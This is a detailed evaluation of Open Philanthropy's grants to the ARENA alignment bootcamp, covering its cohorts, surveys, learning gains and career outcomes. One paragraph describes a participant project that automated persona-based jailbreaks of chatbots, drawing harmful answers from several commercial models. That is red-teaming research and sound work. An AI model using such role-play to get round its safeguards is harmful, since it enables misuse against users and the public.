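# Open Philanthropy's grants to ARENA and what the programme's impact reports show

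## What ARENA is and what Open Philanthropy paid for

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London for people who want to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It teaches machine-learning engineering, including how to write, train, dissect and test neural networks in code. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, began funding ARENA in 2023, and its published grants to the programme total a little under $1.9 million. ARENA publishes impact reports that evaluate individual cohorts, mainly through surveys of participants. Anyone judging the grants has to rely heavily on these reports.

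### The programme

Callum McDougall founded ARENA and still writes and teaches parts of the course. McDougall's profile page, *Callum McDougall*, also lists about six months on the interpretability team at Anthropic, studying what goes on inside neural networks, and a current job in the same field at Google DeepMind. Others run the programme day to day. For the eighth cohort, in summer 2026, James Hindmarch was programme lead, Joly Scriven operations lead and David Quarel head teaching assistant, according to Scriven's *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* (2026).

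The course meets at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office in Shoreditch. Its tenants include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and several other training programmes. The *ARENA 9.0 Call for Applicants* (2026) presents these neighbours as part of what the course offers, and promises discussions of research agendas and chances to collaborate afterwards.

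The teaching falls into five blocks of a week each:

- Neural network fundamentals (optional): how a network turns an input into an output, and how training adjusts it.
- Transformers and interpretability: participants build the kind of network that underlies today's language models, then look inside it to work out which parts do what.
- Reinforcement learning: training by reward, from simple simulated games up to the use of human ratings to shape a chatbot's behaviour.
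- Evaluations of language models: designing tests of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful.
- Capstone project: a short piece of research or engineering, often an attempt to reproduce a published paper, with guidance from mentors.

Most days start with a lecture. Participants then work through coding exercises in pairs while teaching assistants help whoever is stuck. Each evening, participants fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers to pair them with the people they work best with. Guest speakers come at least twice a week. The last week is also a careers week, with talks by people such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Matthew Wearden of MATS, a research mentoring programme that some ARENA alumni later join.

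In *ARENA 2.0 - Impact Report* (2023), Kathryn O'Rourke and Callum McDougall trace ARENA's curriculum to a deep-learning course by the researcher Jacob Hilton and a bootcamp run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The second cohort lasted six weeks and spent four days on "training at scale", which means spreading one training run across many processors. Participants rated that chapter among the lowest, and ARENA decided to move its essential parts into other chapters. ARENA added a chapter on evaluations only after the third cohort. For the eighth, it added material on alignment science (for example, studying models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave) and on AI control, which covers ways of using a model safely even if it may be working against its users.

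It is still unclear how much interpretability ARENA should teach. The subject took up a very large share of the second cohort's time, and O'Rourke and McDougall wanted a better balance. Three years later, a participant in the eighth cohort asked whether ARENA should teach less of it because the industry's priorities had shifted. This matters for the grants because a course that prepares people for alignment work has to keep up with changes in the field.

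ARENA pays for travel to and from London, visas where people need them, accommodation and meals. It pays no stipend, so somebody who leaves paid work to attend gives up about a month of income. In the April 2023 call for applicants, *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, McDougall expected to pay each participant about $3,000 to $4,500 for the six weeks, from which they would cover their own housing. By the third cohort, ARENA had replaced the stipend with fixed sums towards travel and housing. It now books the accommodation itself.

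Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and sit an interview. ARENA selects mainly on technical aptitude, above all in Python programming, and on how likely the applicant is to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development. It uses the second criterion because a person who can train and fine-tune language models is as useful for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, as for making them safer. Scriven also notes that ARENA is not a true entry-level programme, and people arrive with programming ability and some prior interest in the field.

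ARENA's exercises are free online, so people it turns away can still do much of the course. ARENA says it shares them because it gets far more applications than it has places, and because the field needs training that can reach more people. By September 2023, the group chat for people studying the material had more than 300 members.

### The cohorts

There is little documentation of the first cohort. Cody Rushing's *ARENA-work*, a collection of exercises, describes a "2022 Virtual ARENA program" and dates the work to October to December 2022. This program was probably ARENA 1.0. The table's information on later cohorts comes from the calls for applicants and ARENA's reports: O'Rourke and McDougall on the second cohort, the *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report*, the *ARENA 5.0 Impact Report*, the *ARENA 6.0 Impact Report*, the *ARENA 7.0 Impact Report* (2026), and Scriven on the eighth cohort.

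| Cohort | Dates | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Probably October to December 2022, online | Unknown |
| 2.0 | 22 May to 30 June 2023 | At least 16 |
| 3.0 | 8 January to 2 February 2024 (as planned) | 10 to 15 planned in person |
| 4.0 | 2 September to 4 October 2024 | 33 |
| 5.0 | 28 April to 30 May 2025 | 28 |
| 6.0 | 1 September to 3 October 2025 | 27 |
| 7.0 | 5 January to 6 February 2026 | 29 |
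| 8.0 | 25 May to 26 June 2026 | 26 |
| 9.0 | 5 October to 6 November 2026 (as planned) | About 30 planned |

The figure for 2.0 is the number of people who answered the exit survey. The figure for 8.0 excludes one person who dropped out partway. The programme took a total of 143 people from 4.0 to 8.0. As of early December 2026, ARENA does not appear to have published a report on the ninth cohort or a call for applications to a tenth.

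### The grants

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, pays for most of them. So both organisations list the later ARENA grants on their websites.

Open Philanthropy made a small first grant in February 2023, after the online course and before the first cohort in London. Two much larger grants followed, both to organisations other than ARENA. One went to Conjecture, a London AI company that was to host the programme, and the other went to AI Safety Support, a non-profit. Open Philanthropy made both in 2023, probably between February and November.

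Open Philanthropy switched to funding ARENA in pounds in November 2023. It made another grant in pounds in July 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024), and updated the amount in August. By far the largest grant came in January 2025. Open Philanthropy first put it at £817,200, or about $1 million. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) gives a slightly higher sum, following a revision that May.

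| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | ARENA | $18,800 |
| 2023, month unclear | Conjecture, for ARENA | $223,569 |
| 2023, month unclear | AI Safety Support, for ARENA | $146,165 |
| November 2023 | ARENA | £100,000 ($127,350) |
| July 2024 | ARENA | £245,895 ($318,272) |
| January 2025 | ARENA | £845,790 ($1,037,061) |
| Total | | About $1.87 million |

The total is approximate. Open Philanthropy may later have cut the November 2023 grant to £80,268 ($98,186), though its page for that grant lists £100,000. The cut would reduce the total to $1.84 million. In either case, the January 2025 grant accounts for more than half of the total.

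Open Philanthropy does not name cohorts on its grant pages, so it is hard to tell which grant paid for which cohort. The closest evidence is a passing remark in the *ARENA 7.0 Impact Report*, which calls that cohort arguably the most successful "of our 2025 grant period". ARENA 7.0 ran in January and February 2026, so the grant period evidently extended past the end of 2025. It appears to cover ARENA 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0, the three cohorts that began within about a year after the grant.

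The funding for ARENA 8.0 and 9.0 is unclear. In the acknowledgements to the 8.0 report, Scriven thanks Coefficient Giving for its "generous support", which could refer to a new grant for 2026 or to money left over from the old one. No 2026 grant to ARENA seems to be public. If there was one, the total above is too low.

### What the money was for

In February 2023 Open Philanthropy described ARENA as a programme to help people interested in AI safety "improve their technical skills in machine learning". Its descriptions of the other 2023 grants are nearly the same, but use "expertise" instead of "skills". They don't mention what participants should do next.

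In July 2024, Open Philanthropy changed its description of ARENA. It now said the programme gave "talented individuals" what they needed to learn machine-learning engineering, and added "for the purpose of contributing directly to AI alignment in technical roles". It used the same sentence for the January 2025 grant. Read on its own, the new description sets a much more demanding purpose. A participant who learned a great deal and then returned to an ordinary software job would have fully met the 2023 description but not the new one.

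The change most likely came from Open Philanthropy adopting ARENA's description of itself, while ARENA's goal stayed roughly the same. The new sentence is, word for word, ARENA's mission statement in the call for the fourth cohort, *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)* (2024), which was posted in the same month as the grant. ARENA was already aiming at jobs in April 2023, when McDougall's call gave the mission as preparing participants "for full-time careers as research engineers in AI safety".

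Open Philanthropy filed the 2023 grants under potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. It filed the 2024 and 2025 grants under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, which aims to increase the number of people and organisations working on such risks. A grant of that kind succeeds if it adds people to the field, and the research quality of the participants' capstone projects is secondary.

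Open Philanthropy gives no reasoning on any of these pages. Each consists of a few sentences with the amount, the purpose and the focus area. There is no estimate of how many participants would end up in alignment jobs, no comparison with other uses of the money and no condition for renewal. Its staff may well have written such a case internally, but they did not include it with the grants. The only standard the funder has set on those pages is therefore the sentence about purpose, which breaks down into three claims that evidence could support or undermine:

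1. The participants are talented. This is a claim about people before they arrive, so the evidence for it lies in the selection process, the coding test and what applicants had already done.
2. They gain the skills. They should be better at machine-learning engineering when they leave than when they came. A test would show this more reliably than their own ratings of themselves, which are what ARENA mostly collects.
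3. They go on to technical alignment work. This takes longer to show, because few people change careers in the five weeks between the first survey and the last.

ARENA judges itself by four criteria similar to these: finding strong participants, teaching them, integrating them into the AI safety community and speeding up their move into the field. Only the community criterion has no clear counterpart in the funder's sentence, apart from a mention of ARENA's "environment". It is probably best understood as a means to the third claim, since people who know others in a field tend to hear about its jobs.

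Recruiting talented participants also makes career outcomes weaker evidence of the course's effect. The more able and committed participants are on arrival, the more likely they would have found alignment work without ARENA.

"Technical alignment work" also needs a definition. A research engineering job at Apollo Research clearly counts. A fellowship such as MATS is further training and may not lead to a job. Policy work falls outside the wording, which matters because O'Rourke and McDougall found that some participants left the second cohort more interested in AI governance than when they arrived. The pair valued governance work highly and considered offering more of it, but acknowledged that they had set out to train people for technical safety.

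## What ARENA's reports say participants gained

ARENA has used its four criteria (recruitment, teaching, community and careers) since the fourth cohort. For the second cohort, O'Rourke and McDougall used three goals, including one that ARENA no longer lists, which was to help participants form their own views on competing approaches to alignment. That goal is hard to score because, as they pointed out, there is no correct belief to check participants' views against.

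Recruitment and teaching are the two that bear on the funder's claims about talent and skill.

### The surveys

Participants fill in a survey before the first day and an exit survey on the last day. They answer many of the questions with a rating out of 10. On the skill questions, 1 means a complete beginner and 10 a complete expert. Other questions are multiple choice or open, and one of the open questions is about the most valuable thing the participant gained. Staff identify recurring themes in the open answers and count how many participants mention each one, so one answer can count towards several themes.

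ARENA surveyed all 26 people who finished the eighth cohort and all 29 in the seventh. This removes the common worry that only happy participants reply to course surveys.

In the table, paired figures are averages before the course and at the end.

| Cohort | Applications | Participants | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Enjoyment | Confidence that AI safety is the right field |
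|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | About 350 | 33 | 5.6 out of 7 (end only) | 5.4 out of 7 (end only) | 6.0 out of 7 (end only) | 9.1 | 7.7 to 8.2 |
| 5.0 | About 350 | 28 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.9 to 8.4 |
| 6.0 | About 280 | 27 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 8.9 | 7.7 to 8.4 |
| 7.0 | About 370 | 29 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 9.7 | 8.3 to 8.7 |
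| 8.0 | 571 | 26 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 8.8 | 7.4 to 8.7 |

For ARENA 4.0, participants rated their skill only at the end, and out of 7, so that cohort's gain can't be calculated. A few of the other figures vary within or between reports, but not by enough to affect the overall findings. For example, ARENA gives the sixth cohort's starting scores in interpretability and evaluations as 3.7 and 4.2 in one place and as 3.4 and 3.9 in another. The lower pair are the fifth cohort's scores, probably carried over by mistake.

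### Who gets in

ARENA makes a fairly strong case that it attracts talented participants. It gives two figures for how many applicants it accepted to the eighth cohort, 30 and 35. The higher figure fits better with its report that 27 people started and 8 could not come. On that figure, ARENA accepted about one applicant in 16, compared with about one in 11 for the fourth cohort.

Participants' backgrounds are better evidence of their ability than the number of applications, which mostly reflects demand. Ten of the 33 people in the fourth cohort had worked as software engineers for more than four years. In the fifth, 11 of 28 held or were pursuing doctorates in technical fields, and four had already published work on AI safety. The eighth was the most academic so far, with 12 of 26 holding or pursuing doctorates, in subjects that included epidemiology and particle physics. In both the fifth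 and sixth cohorts, one participant gave the others a guest talk on a subject they knew well. The course also takes people without such credentials. The youngest member of the sixth cohort was an 18-year-old student, and ARENA noticed that undergraduates were doing unusually well in its selection process.

ARENA also cites participants' self-ratings on arrival as a sign of their quality, which is much weaker evidence. In the eighth cohort, these averaged 5.7 for neural network fundamentals and 4.3 for PyTorch, the standard software library for building networks. Every participant has also taken ARENA's coding test, but ARENA publishes no scores from it. In a footnote to the *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report*, staff say they keep some details of selection private to avoid problems in later rounds. That is a good reason to withhold the questions, but an average score would reveal little.

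ARENA also interprets the self-ratings differently depending on whether they rise or fall. When the seventh cohort rated itself higher than earlier ones in reinforcement learning and evaluations, ARENA took this as a sign of an especially strong group. When the eighth rated itself lower, ARENA attributed this to doctoral students from other fields being very aware of what they did not know. Either explanation could be right, but the ratings are not measuring talent if only high ratings count as evidence about it.

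### What they learned

Between the two surveys, average self-rated skill in interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations rose by about 2.4 to 3.6 points in every cohort from the fifth on. The rise in neural network fundamentals, which participants already knew better when they arrived, was usually smaller, at 1.2 to 2.5 points. Questions about specific tasks give better evidence than these broad ratings. In the eighth cohort, participants' average confidence that they could build a PPO agent, a standard reinforcement-learning program, rose from 2.9 to 7.6. Their confidence in finding a circuit, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour, rose from 4.3 to 7.9. Their confidence in building a small transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 gave themselves full marks.

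A rating of 6 in reinforcement learning is hard to interpret, whereas someone who has just written a PPO agent has decent grounds for thinking they could write another. But they had a partner, guided exercises and teaching assistants to help them, and nobody seems to have checked whether they could still do it six months later.

ARENA also published less favourable feedback. Around ten of the 26 participants in the eighth cohort criticised the morning lectures, most often for going too fast. In the interpretability week, some people said that they and others had got only about halfway through the intended material.

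ARENA also asks how long participants would have needed to reach the same level by themselves. The eighth cohort's average guesses were 2.6 weeks for the fundamentals, 2.4 for transformers and interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations:

2.6 + 2.4 + 3.3 + 1.3 = 9.6 weeks

ARENA teaches this material in four weeks, so on these guesses it saves each participant 5.6 weeks and is about 2.4 times as fast as studying alone. These figures exclude the capstone week. For earlier cohorts, the estimate for studying alone was between 9.3 and 10.8 weeks. That range uses the sum of the fourth cohort's weekly figures, not the 10.2 weeks given in its report.

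The time saved varies a lot by subject. Reinforcement learning accounts for 2.3 of the 5.6 weeks and evaluations for only 0.3. Yet the fifth cohort's rating of its ability to design evaluations rose from 4.2 to 9.0, one of the largest rises in confidence that ARENA has reported. The same people thought they could have learned the subject alone in 1.3 weeks, and ARENA concluded that the evaluations week needed work. So a large rise in ratings can show that people learned something even if they didn't need a course in London to learn it.

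The estimate of 9.6 weeks is a guess, since most participants never studied the material alone. It may understate ARENA's contribution by leaving out the value of the curriculum. The fourth cohort's question assumed that someone studying alone would have ARENA's exercises, and if later cohorts understood it the same way, the time saved reflects only the teaching and the setting.

The 9.6-week figure also assumes that someone studying alone would finish, so it is far too low for anyone who would have given up. One participant in the eighth cohort said that ARENA's main benefit was that "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", not that it was faster. A member of the fifth cohort had started the material at home and was losing momentum after a week. ARENA agrees that structure and motivation are a large part of what the in-person course adds.

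Some people do finish alone. Zhang (2026), in *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, rates the experience 9 out of 10 for usefulness and enjoyment, while warning that studying alone can be isolating. Zhang is a software engineer who met machine learning during a master's degree, a background that would not stand out at ARENA. One success says little about how many others start and stop, since people who abandon a course rarely write about it. (Zhang also links to a call for applicants to ARENA 10.0, so a tenth cohort is on the way after all.)

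### Why participants valued LISA

Participants gave the shared office some of their highest marks. The fourth to eighth cohorts rated its value at 8.9, 9.6, 9.7, 9.9 and 9.4 out of 10, respectively. In the eighth cohort, 21 of 26 participants gave it a 10.

In their comments, many participants mention lunch and dinner, where they could ask working researchers what they did all day and which problems they thought were important. Others liked having peers at the same stage who could keep them motivated. Some members of the seventh cohort said ARENA was the first place where they had not felt alone in their interest in AI safety. Participants also mentioned more ordinary advantages, such as not having to think about food.

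Participants' answers to an open question about their most valuable gain support this. In the fourth cohort, the most common answer was meeting talented and like-minded people, ahead of skills. In the sixth, 14 people mentioned connections, 13 confidence and 11 skills. In the eighth, skills came first, with 18 mentions to 12 for connections. One member of the fifth cohort reasoned that the exercises were online anyway, so the people must have been the most valuable part.

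The office is also getting crowded. Four participants in the eighth cohort said the crowding affected their concentration, and some complained about talks held right beside the main working area.

These ratings are good evidence that participants liked being at LISA and thought it useful. They are weaker evidence of how useful it was, partly because the scores are so close to the maximum and partly because no one surveyed took the same course elsewhere.

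### How far to trust the ratings

ARENA surveys only the people who took the course, so its surveys cannot directly show what similar people would have learned in the same five weeks without it. This is a smaller problem for skills than for jobs, because hardly anyone learns transformers, reinforcement learning and evaluations in a month without deliberately studying them.

Across the fifth to eighth cohorts, 26 people won a place but did not take it up at the time, usually because of visas, availability or other personal circumstances. They had passed the same selection process as the participants, so they could serve as a rough comparison group. ARENA could send them the same two surveys, leaving out the few who deferred to a later cohort.

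Another difficulty is that people's sense of what a score means changes as they learn. Suppose someone rates themselves 4 in reinforcement learning, discovers how large the subject is, and rates themselves 6 at the end of the course. Looking back, they might rate their starting point 2. The survey would record a gain of two points, but by their later standard they gained four.

After the sixth cohort, some participants said the ratings might have missed how much they had improved. ARENA acknowledged the problem, called it difficult "to solve robustly", and pointed to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. The admission is fair, but it covers only errors that would understate participants' improvement.

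For the seventh cohort, ARENA added an exit survey question asking participants how accurately they had judged their knowledge five weeks before. About equal numbers said they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. ARENA found no clear trend and called self-assessment "an imperfect mechanism". In the eighth cohort, most people thought they had been broadly accurate, a significant minority thought they had underrated themselves, and only two thought they had overrated themselves. If that minority is right, their starting scores were too low and the recorded gains are somewhat too large. After the sixth cohort, ARENA had worried about the opposite error.

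The check is useful, but it uses one self-assessment to test another and doesn't produce a corrected figure. ARENA could get one by asking participants on the last day to re-score their starting skill on the same scale, then comparing that with their final score.

Participants may also want to see progress after spending a month on the programme, and they answer on the last day, to the people who have just taught, housed and fed them. But the average error would have to be about three points to erase the gains in the three main subjects, which seems very unlikely, so participants almost certainly learned a good deal. The exact number of points deserves little weight, as do small differences between cohorts of fewer than 35 people.

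Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose in every cohort, by 1.3 points in the eighth, but this rise is not evidence of success by itself. ARENA also counts it as a success when someone discovers that the field is not for them, which is reasonable for a course that lets people test their fit. This may have happened to two people in the fourth cohort who ended less certain.

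A short marked test of the course material, given at the start and end of the programme, would settle much of this. Repeating the entrance coding test would not, because applicants already have to program well to get in. In 2023 O'Rourke and McDougall wrote that they would find a way to see how well people had learned "through methods other than self-reporting". They proposed a metric for the open-ended exercises and a standard way to evaluate each capstone on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and replicability, and engineering quality. Three years later, ARENA's published reports on the fourth to eighth cohorts contain no test results or capstone marks.

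### The capstone projects

Capstone projects are the only direct evidence of participants' skill that outsiders can inspect, and some are impressive. In the second cohort, one group automated a method of bypassing chatbots' safeguards by having them play a character. In tests across 43 kinds of misuse, the method drew harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and a third model. Another project examined the internals of a maze-solving network to find out how it had come to pursue the wrong goal. The *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report* links to two more projects, and staff thought that many from that cohort could be good enough to publish with further work.

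ARENA picked these examples because they were good, so they are weak evidence about the typical participant. Experienced mentors helped with several of them, and some of the second cohort kept working on their projects long after the course ended. There is also no earlier work to compare a capstone with, so a strong project by someone with a doctorate and years of programming may owe more to that background than to the previous four weeks. The later reports mention capstones mostly as something participants enjoyed or wanted more time for. If someone outside the programme marked all of a cohort's projects against the five points from 2023, readers would at least know what an average project looks like.

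## How many participants took safety jobs, and whether ARENA was the cause

The funder's last stated aim is for participants to go on to technical alignment work. ARENA's evidence for this comes mostly from its exit survey. On the last day, some participants already have a full-time AI safety position that they are due to start or continue within about four months. Others are partway through a hiring process, are applying for positions, or intend to apply.

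| Cohort | Participants | Confirmed full-time offers | In a hiring process | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 33 | 4 | Not given | 24 |
| 5.0 | 28 | 8 | Not given | 19 (13 applying, 6 planning) |
| 6.0 | 27 | 4 | At least 2 | 23 (15 applying, 8 planning) |
| 7.0 | 29 | Not given | 4 | 25 (14 applying, 11 planning) |
| 8.0 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 13 (8 applying, 5 planning) |

The columns overlap a little for 6.0, where one of the 23 also held an offer.

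Probably no one in the seventh cohort had received an offer, since the 4 people in hiring processes, the 14 applying and the 11 planning to apply add up to all 29 participants. (The summary of the *ARENA 7.0 Impact Report* divides them slightly differently, with 24 applying or planning to apply and one person who worked on alignment part-time and didn't want to go full-time.) Yet ARENA called this cohort arguably the most successful of its grant period. Its members also gave the highest score ARENA has reported, 9.1 out of 10, when asked whether the programme had left them in a stronger position to work in technical AI safety, so that score is a poor guide to how many people have jobs.

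Across the five cohorts, 22 of 143 participants (about 15%) left with a confirmed offer. Roughly 110 left still looking for a safety job or planning to look for one. Their intentions are weak evidence of ARENA's effect, because ARENA selects people who seem likely to pursue AI safety, and most of them would presumably have said something similar when they applied. The number of them who found work matters more, but ARENA has not published it.

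### Offers that came before the course

ARENA acknowledged in its report on the fifth cohort that most of the eight people with offers already had them when the course began. The *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* says the same of all six in the eighth cohort. ARENA can't have caused these offers. If "most" means at least five, at least 11 of the 22 offers predate the course, so at most 11 of the 143 participants (8%) can have gained a full-time offer during it.

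The real number may be lower, because ARENA does not say when the other eight offers were made, four in the fourth cohort and four in the sixth. For the sixth, ARENA counted offers "to pursue (or to continue pursuing)" full-time safety work, which would include someone on leave from an existing job. The fifth cohort's offers also included places on doctoral programmes, which many people would not call jobs.

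The number of offers in a cohort seems to depend partly on whom ARENA admits. The fifth cohort included eight people who were already alignment researchers, and the eighth included eight who came from safety jobs, fellowships or independent research. These people probably held many of the offers reported at the end, although ARENA does not link participants' backgrounds to their offers. A cohort with more people from outside the field would start with fewer offers, and could end with fewer even if the course did more for its members.

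ARENA replies in the fifth cohort's report that people with jobs lined up came largely because the course would help them do those jobs better. This is a reasonable defence, since someone about to start work on evaluations could well be more useful after a week of designing them, and the funder's wording covers people in technical alignment roles whether or not ARENA got them the job. But helping someone do a job better is a different benefit from adding a person to the field, and ARENA has much less evidence for it. Nobody can say on the last day of the course how much better they will be at a job they haven't started. ARENA could ask participants or their managers six months later.

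The benefit also depends on what the person already knows. Programme lead James Hindmarch, posting as JamesH, once discussed somebody's acquaintance who seemed more than capable of teaching themselves interpretability. He thought ARENA might still help with reinforcement learning or evaluations, but that for interpretability alone "there would probably be better ways to spend their time". His advice suggests that the gain for people already in the field could be anywhere from large to almost nothing.

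Scriven's description of the eighth cohort's results as "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool" is too strong, because the cohort's six confirmed offers went to people who were entering or staying in that pool anyway.

### Jobs and interviews that participants credit to ARENA

Hiring processes are more promising evidence, because some participants said theirs had begun through ARENA. At least two people in the sixth cohort said this, one in the seventh and two in the eighth, so at least five among 82 people. Another member of the sixth cohort had found a part-time safety role through ARENA, the only actual position that a participant traces to the programme in the reports on the fourth to eighth cohorts.

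The 8.0 report calls its two cases "counterfactual placements", although both people were only candidates for jobs. "Counterfactual" means that this would not have happened without ARENA, and the evidence for that is the participants' own account. Participants are well placed to know how they heard about a vacancy or met an employer, but less able to judge whether they would have found a similar vacancy some other way a month later.

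A reader of the *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report* asked in the comments how four people in the fourth cohort had got through full hiring processes in about a month, and what would have happened without ARENA. The reader wondered whether the employers were based at LISA. ARENA had told another commenter that the four were "immediate transitions to AI safety roles", but does not appear to have answered this question. The later reports suggest another explanation, which is that some of the four had applied for their jobs, or even accepted them, before they came to London. The answer matters because, if none of them had, the fourth cohort would be ARENA's best evidence of placing people quickly.

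### Why the last day is too early to count

All of this could also make ARENA look worse than it is. Hiring often takes months, and someone who first thinks of applying to a safety organisation in week three will rarely have a contract by week five. The survey also leaves out jobs that start more than about four months later. Students' later jobs are an even bigger omission. O'Rourke and McDougall pointed out in *ARENA 2.0* that many members of the second cohort were undergraduates who would not have jobs for at least a year or two. The same is true of some of the 13 students and recent doctoral students in the seventh cohort.

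Fellowships cause a similar problem. A participant who goes from ARENA to MATS and then to a research job may have benefited a great deal, but the count of full-time offers can leave out both steps. Several people from the second cohort went straight to a summer research fellowship in Cambridge, and O'Rourke and McDougall were excited about such routes.

Scriven expects "the fuller picture" for the eighth cohort to emerge over the following months. It probably will, but only if someone collects the data. The count of safety jobs at the end of the programme includes some that ARENA didn't cause, and it may miss many participants who enter the field later. An outsider can't calculate how far these errors offset each other.

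### Would the same people have found jobs anyway?

Even if a follow-up showed that half of all participants were working in AI safety two years later, it would be unclear how many of them got those jobs because of ARENA. ARENA might have taught them skills that employers wanted, or introduced them to the right people. Having ARENA on their CVs might have impressed employers regardless of what they learned, which economists call signalling. Or ARENA might have picked people who would have found safety jobs anyway, which is a selection effect.

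*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a LessWrong post by a former participant who later worked as a teaching assistant on the course, first described ARENA as working mainly by signalling. In the comments, the author moved towards selection as the explanation. Four people had gone from ARBOx, a compressed two-week version of the course, to elite fellowships, and the author had a hunch that all four would have had a very good chance of getting in without it. ARENA, ARBOx and the fellowships select people in similar ways, so anyone who gets into one is likely to get into another, regardless of how much they learned from the first.

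Hindmarch replied that the ARBOx alumni could just as well be evidence that a structured course makes people stronger applicants. Four successes with no comparison group can't show which explanation is right. Hindmarch and the post's author also disagreed less than the post's framing suggests. The author accepted that ARENA adds value compared with not attending, since people work much harder there than they otherwise would, and objected mainly that a different programme would add more.

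Hindmarch also mentioned much better evidence, ARENA's finding that attending had an effect on people near the borderline for admission. The last few people to get in and the first few to miss out should be similar in ability and commitment, so if those who got in do noticeably better afterwards, selection is an unlikely explanation. Hindmarch conceded that signalling could still account for the difference.

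ARENA has not published this check, so the size of the effect, the number of people and the outcome measured are unknown. Each cohort has about 30 places and can have only a handful of borderline applicants, so chance differences in a few people's careers could change the result. The check also covers only borderline applicants. The strongest participants probably depended on ARENA less, especially those who already had a job waiting. Still, this is the most direct evidence anyone has mentioned on whether ARENA changes careers, and even a short anonymised summary would be more useful than another round of satisfaction scores.

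Hindmarch said ARENA surveys participants at the start and end because counterfactuals are hard to measure. The surveys help measure learning, but they don't help much in judging whether ARENA led to a job, since a participant's confidence can rise from 7 to 9 even if an employer would have hired them anyway.

Even when ARENA clearly got someone hired, the benefit to the field depends on who would otherwise have filled the job. If a graduate narrowly beats another good candidate for a safety organisation's only vacancy, the graduate's career changes completely, but the field gains only the difference between the two candidates, minus anything lost if the other one gives up on safety. The gain is much larger if the post would otherwise have stayed empty. O'Rourke and McDougall described jobs at the top safety labs as rare and highly competitive, but they thought there was enough demand for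 skilled people to make ARENA worthwhile. Their evidence was one participant's job and another's final-round interview, which is weak support for a claim about the whole market. ARENA was still calling the job market highly competitive in 2026.

### What happened to earlier participants

The first cohort had only five full-time participants. About a year later, in the comments on the 2.0 report, McDougall wrote that all five had gone on to do exciting things. Between them they had:

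- interned at CHAI, an academic centre for AI alignment
- worked with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, including on papers
- built a community around open-source interpretability tools
- taken an interpretability job at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group
- joined MATS
- done a trial period at Leap Labs
- received funding for independent research on getting models to reveal what they know

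Some people are counted under more than one item. The record is strong for such a small group, and this is the only cohort for which ARENA has reported what everyone did after the course. But only one of the seven items is clearly a job, and people who joined an unknown course in its first year may have been unusually committed.

OpenAI hired one member of the second cohort for its team that evaluates dangerous capabilities, and another reached the final interview rounds for a research engineering job at DeepMind. After the course, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic also contacted ARENA to ask about promising participants. That suggests employers saw some value in the programme, since they could have waited for applications.

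Later evidence is more scattered. In its call for the seventh cohort, ARENA (2025) lists alumni at Apollo Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, which measures what AI systems can do without human help. Others had joined fellowships or founded safety organisations. The list has no numbers, so these could be a large share of alumni or a dozen people.

From the fifth cohort on, participants could talk one-to-one with former participants now working in AI safety. Liza Tennant, a fifth-cohort participant, returned as a guest speaker for the next three cohorts and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind. Her case illustrates the selection problem, because she already knew enough about reinforcement learning to give a guest talk to her own cohort while taking the course.

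O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact the second cohort after about six months and ask what people were doing, whether ARENA had helped them get hired, and whether they used the skills and contacts they had gained. No results seem to be public, and the reports on the fourth to eighth cohorts don't give a count of where earlier participants ended up. LISA or Coefficient Giving may have tracked alumni privately, since a funder would have good reason to do so when deciding whether to renew a grant.

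A small programme can keep track of its alumni's careers. LASR Labs, which is also based at LISA, tells applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. That figure has the same attribution problem as ARENA's, and LASR Labs teaches research rather than basic engineering, so its participants may be closer to a job when they start. ARENA already knows enough of its alumni to arrange career conversations with them. It could also ask people who turned down places what they did next. At least one person offered a place in the sixth cohort turned it down for another job.

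### Whether ARENA trains people for capabilities work

The most uncomfortable possibility is that some participants use their new skills to make AI more powerful. One reader who had skimmed the 2.0 report said it sounded as though ARENA had "successfully trained a cohort of potential capabilities researchers".

McDougall agreed that this was a valuable point and that the report should have discussed it better. The reply was mainly that ARENA had chosen people who already knew about alignment, advertised where such people would see it, and put them in an office with alignment researchers. Every participant had picked a capstone project related to alignment, though this wasn't strictly required, and nearly half were still working on theirs. The median participant put their chance of pursuing a career in technical AI safety above 70%. McDougall acknowledged that such answers might not be reliable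 and that some risk remained.

Another commenter thought ARENA chose its participants well but worried that they might reluctantly end up in capabilities work because alignment jobs were less stable, paid less and were harder to find. The commenter expected participants' first year after the programme to be a poor guide to where they would be in two or three years.

In response, McDougall cited the first cohort's record and personal experience. After attending Redwood Research's bootcamp, McDougall had quit a job to work on alignment full-time, despite not yet being ready to apply for full-time positions, and credited the motivation and community as well as the skills. McDougall said it would be a reason to reconsider if check-ins at least a year later found a "nontrivial fraction" of the first two cohorts working in capabilities, but that this did not seem at all likely.

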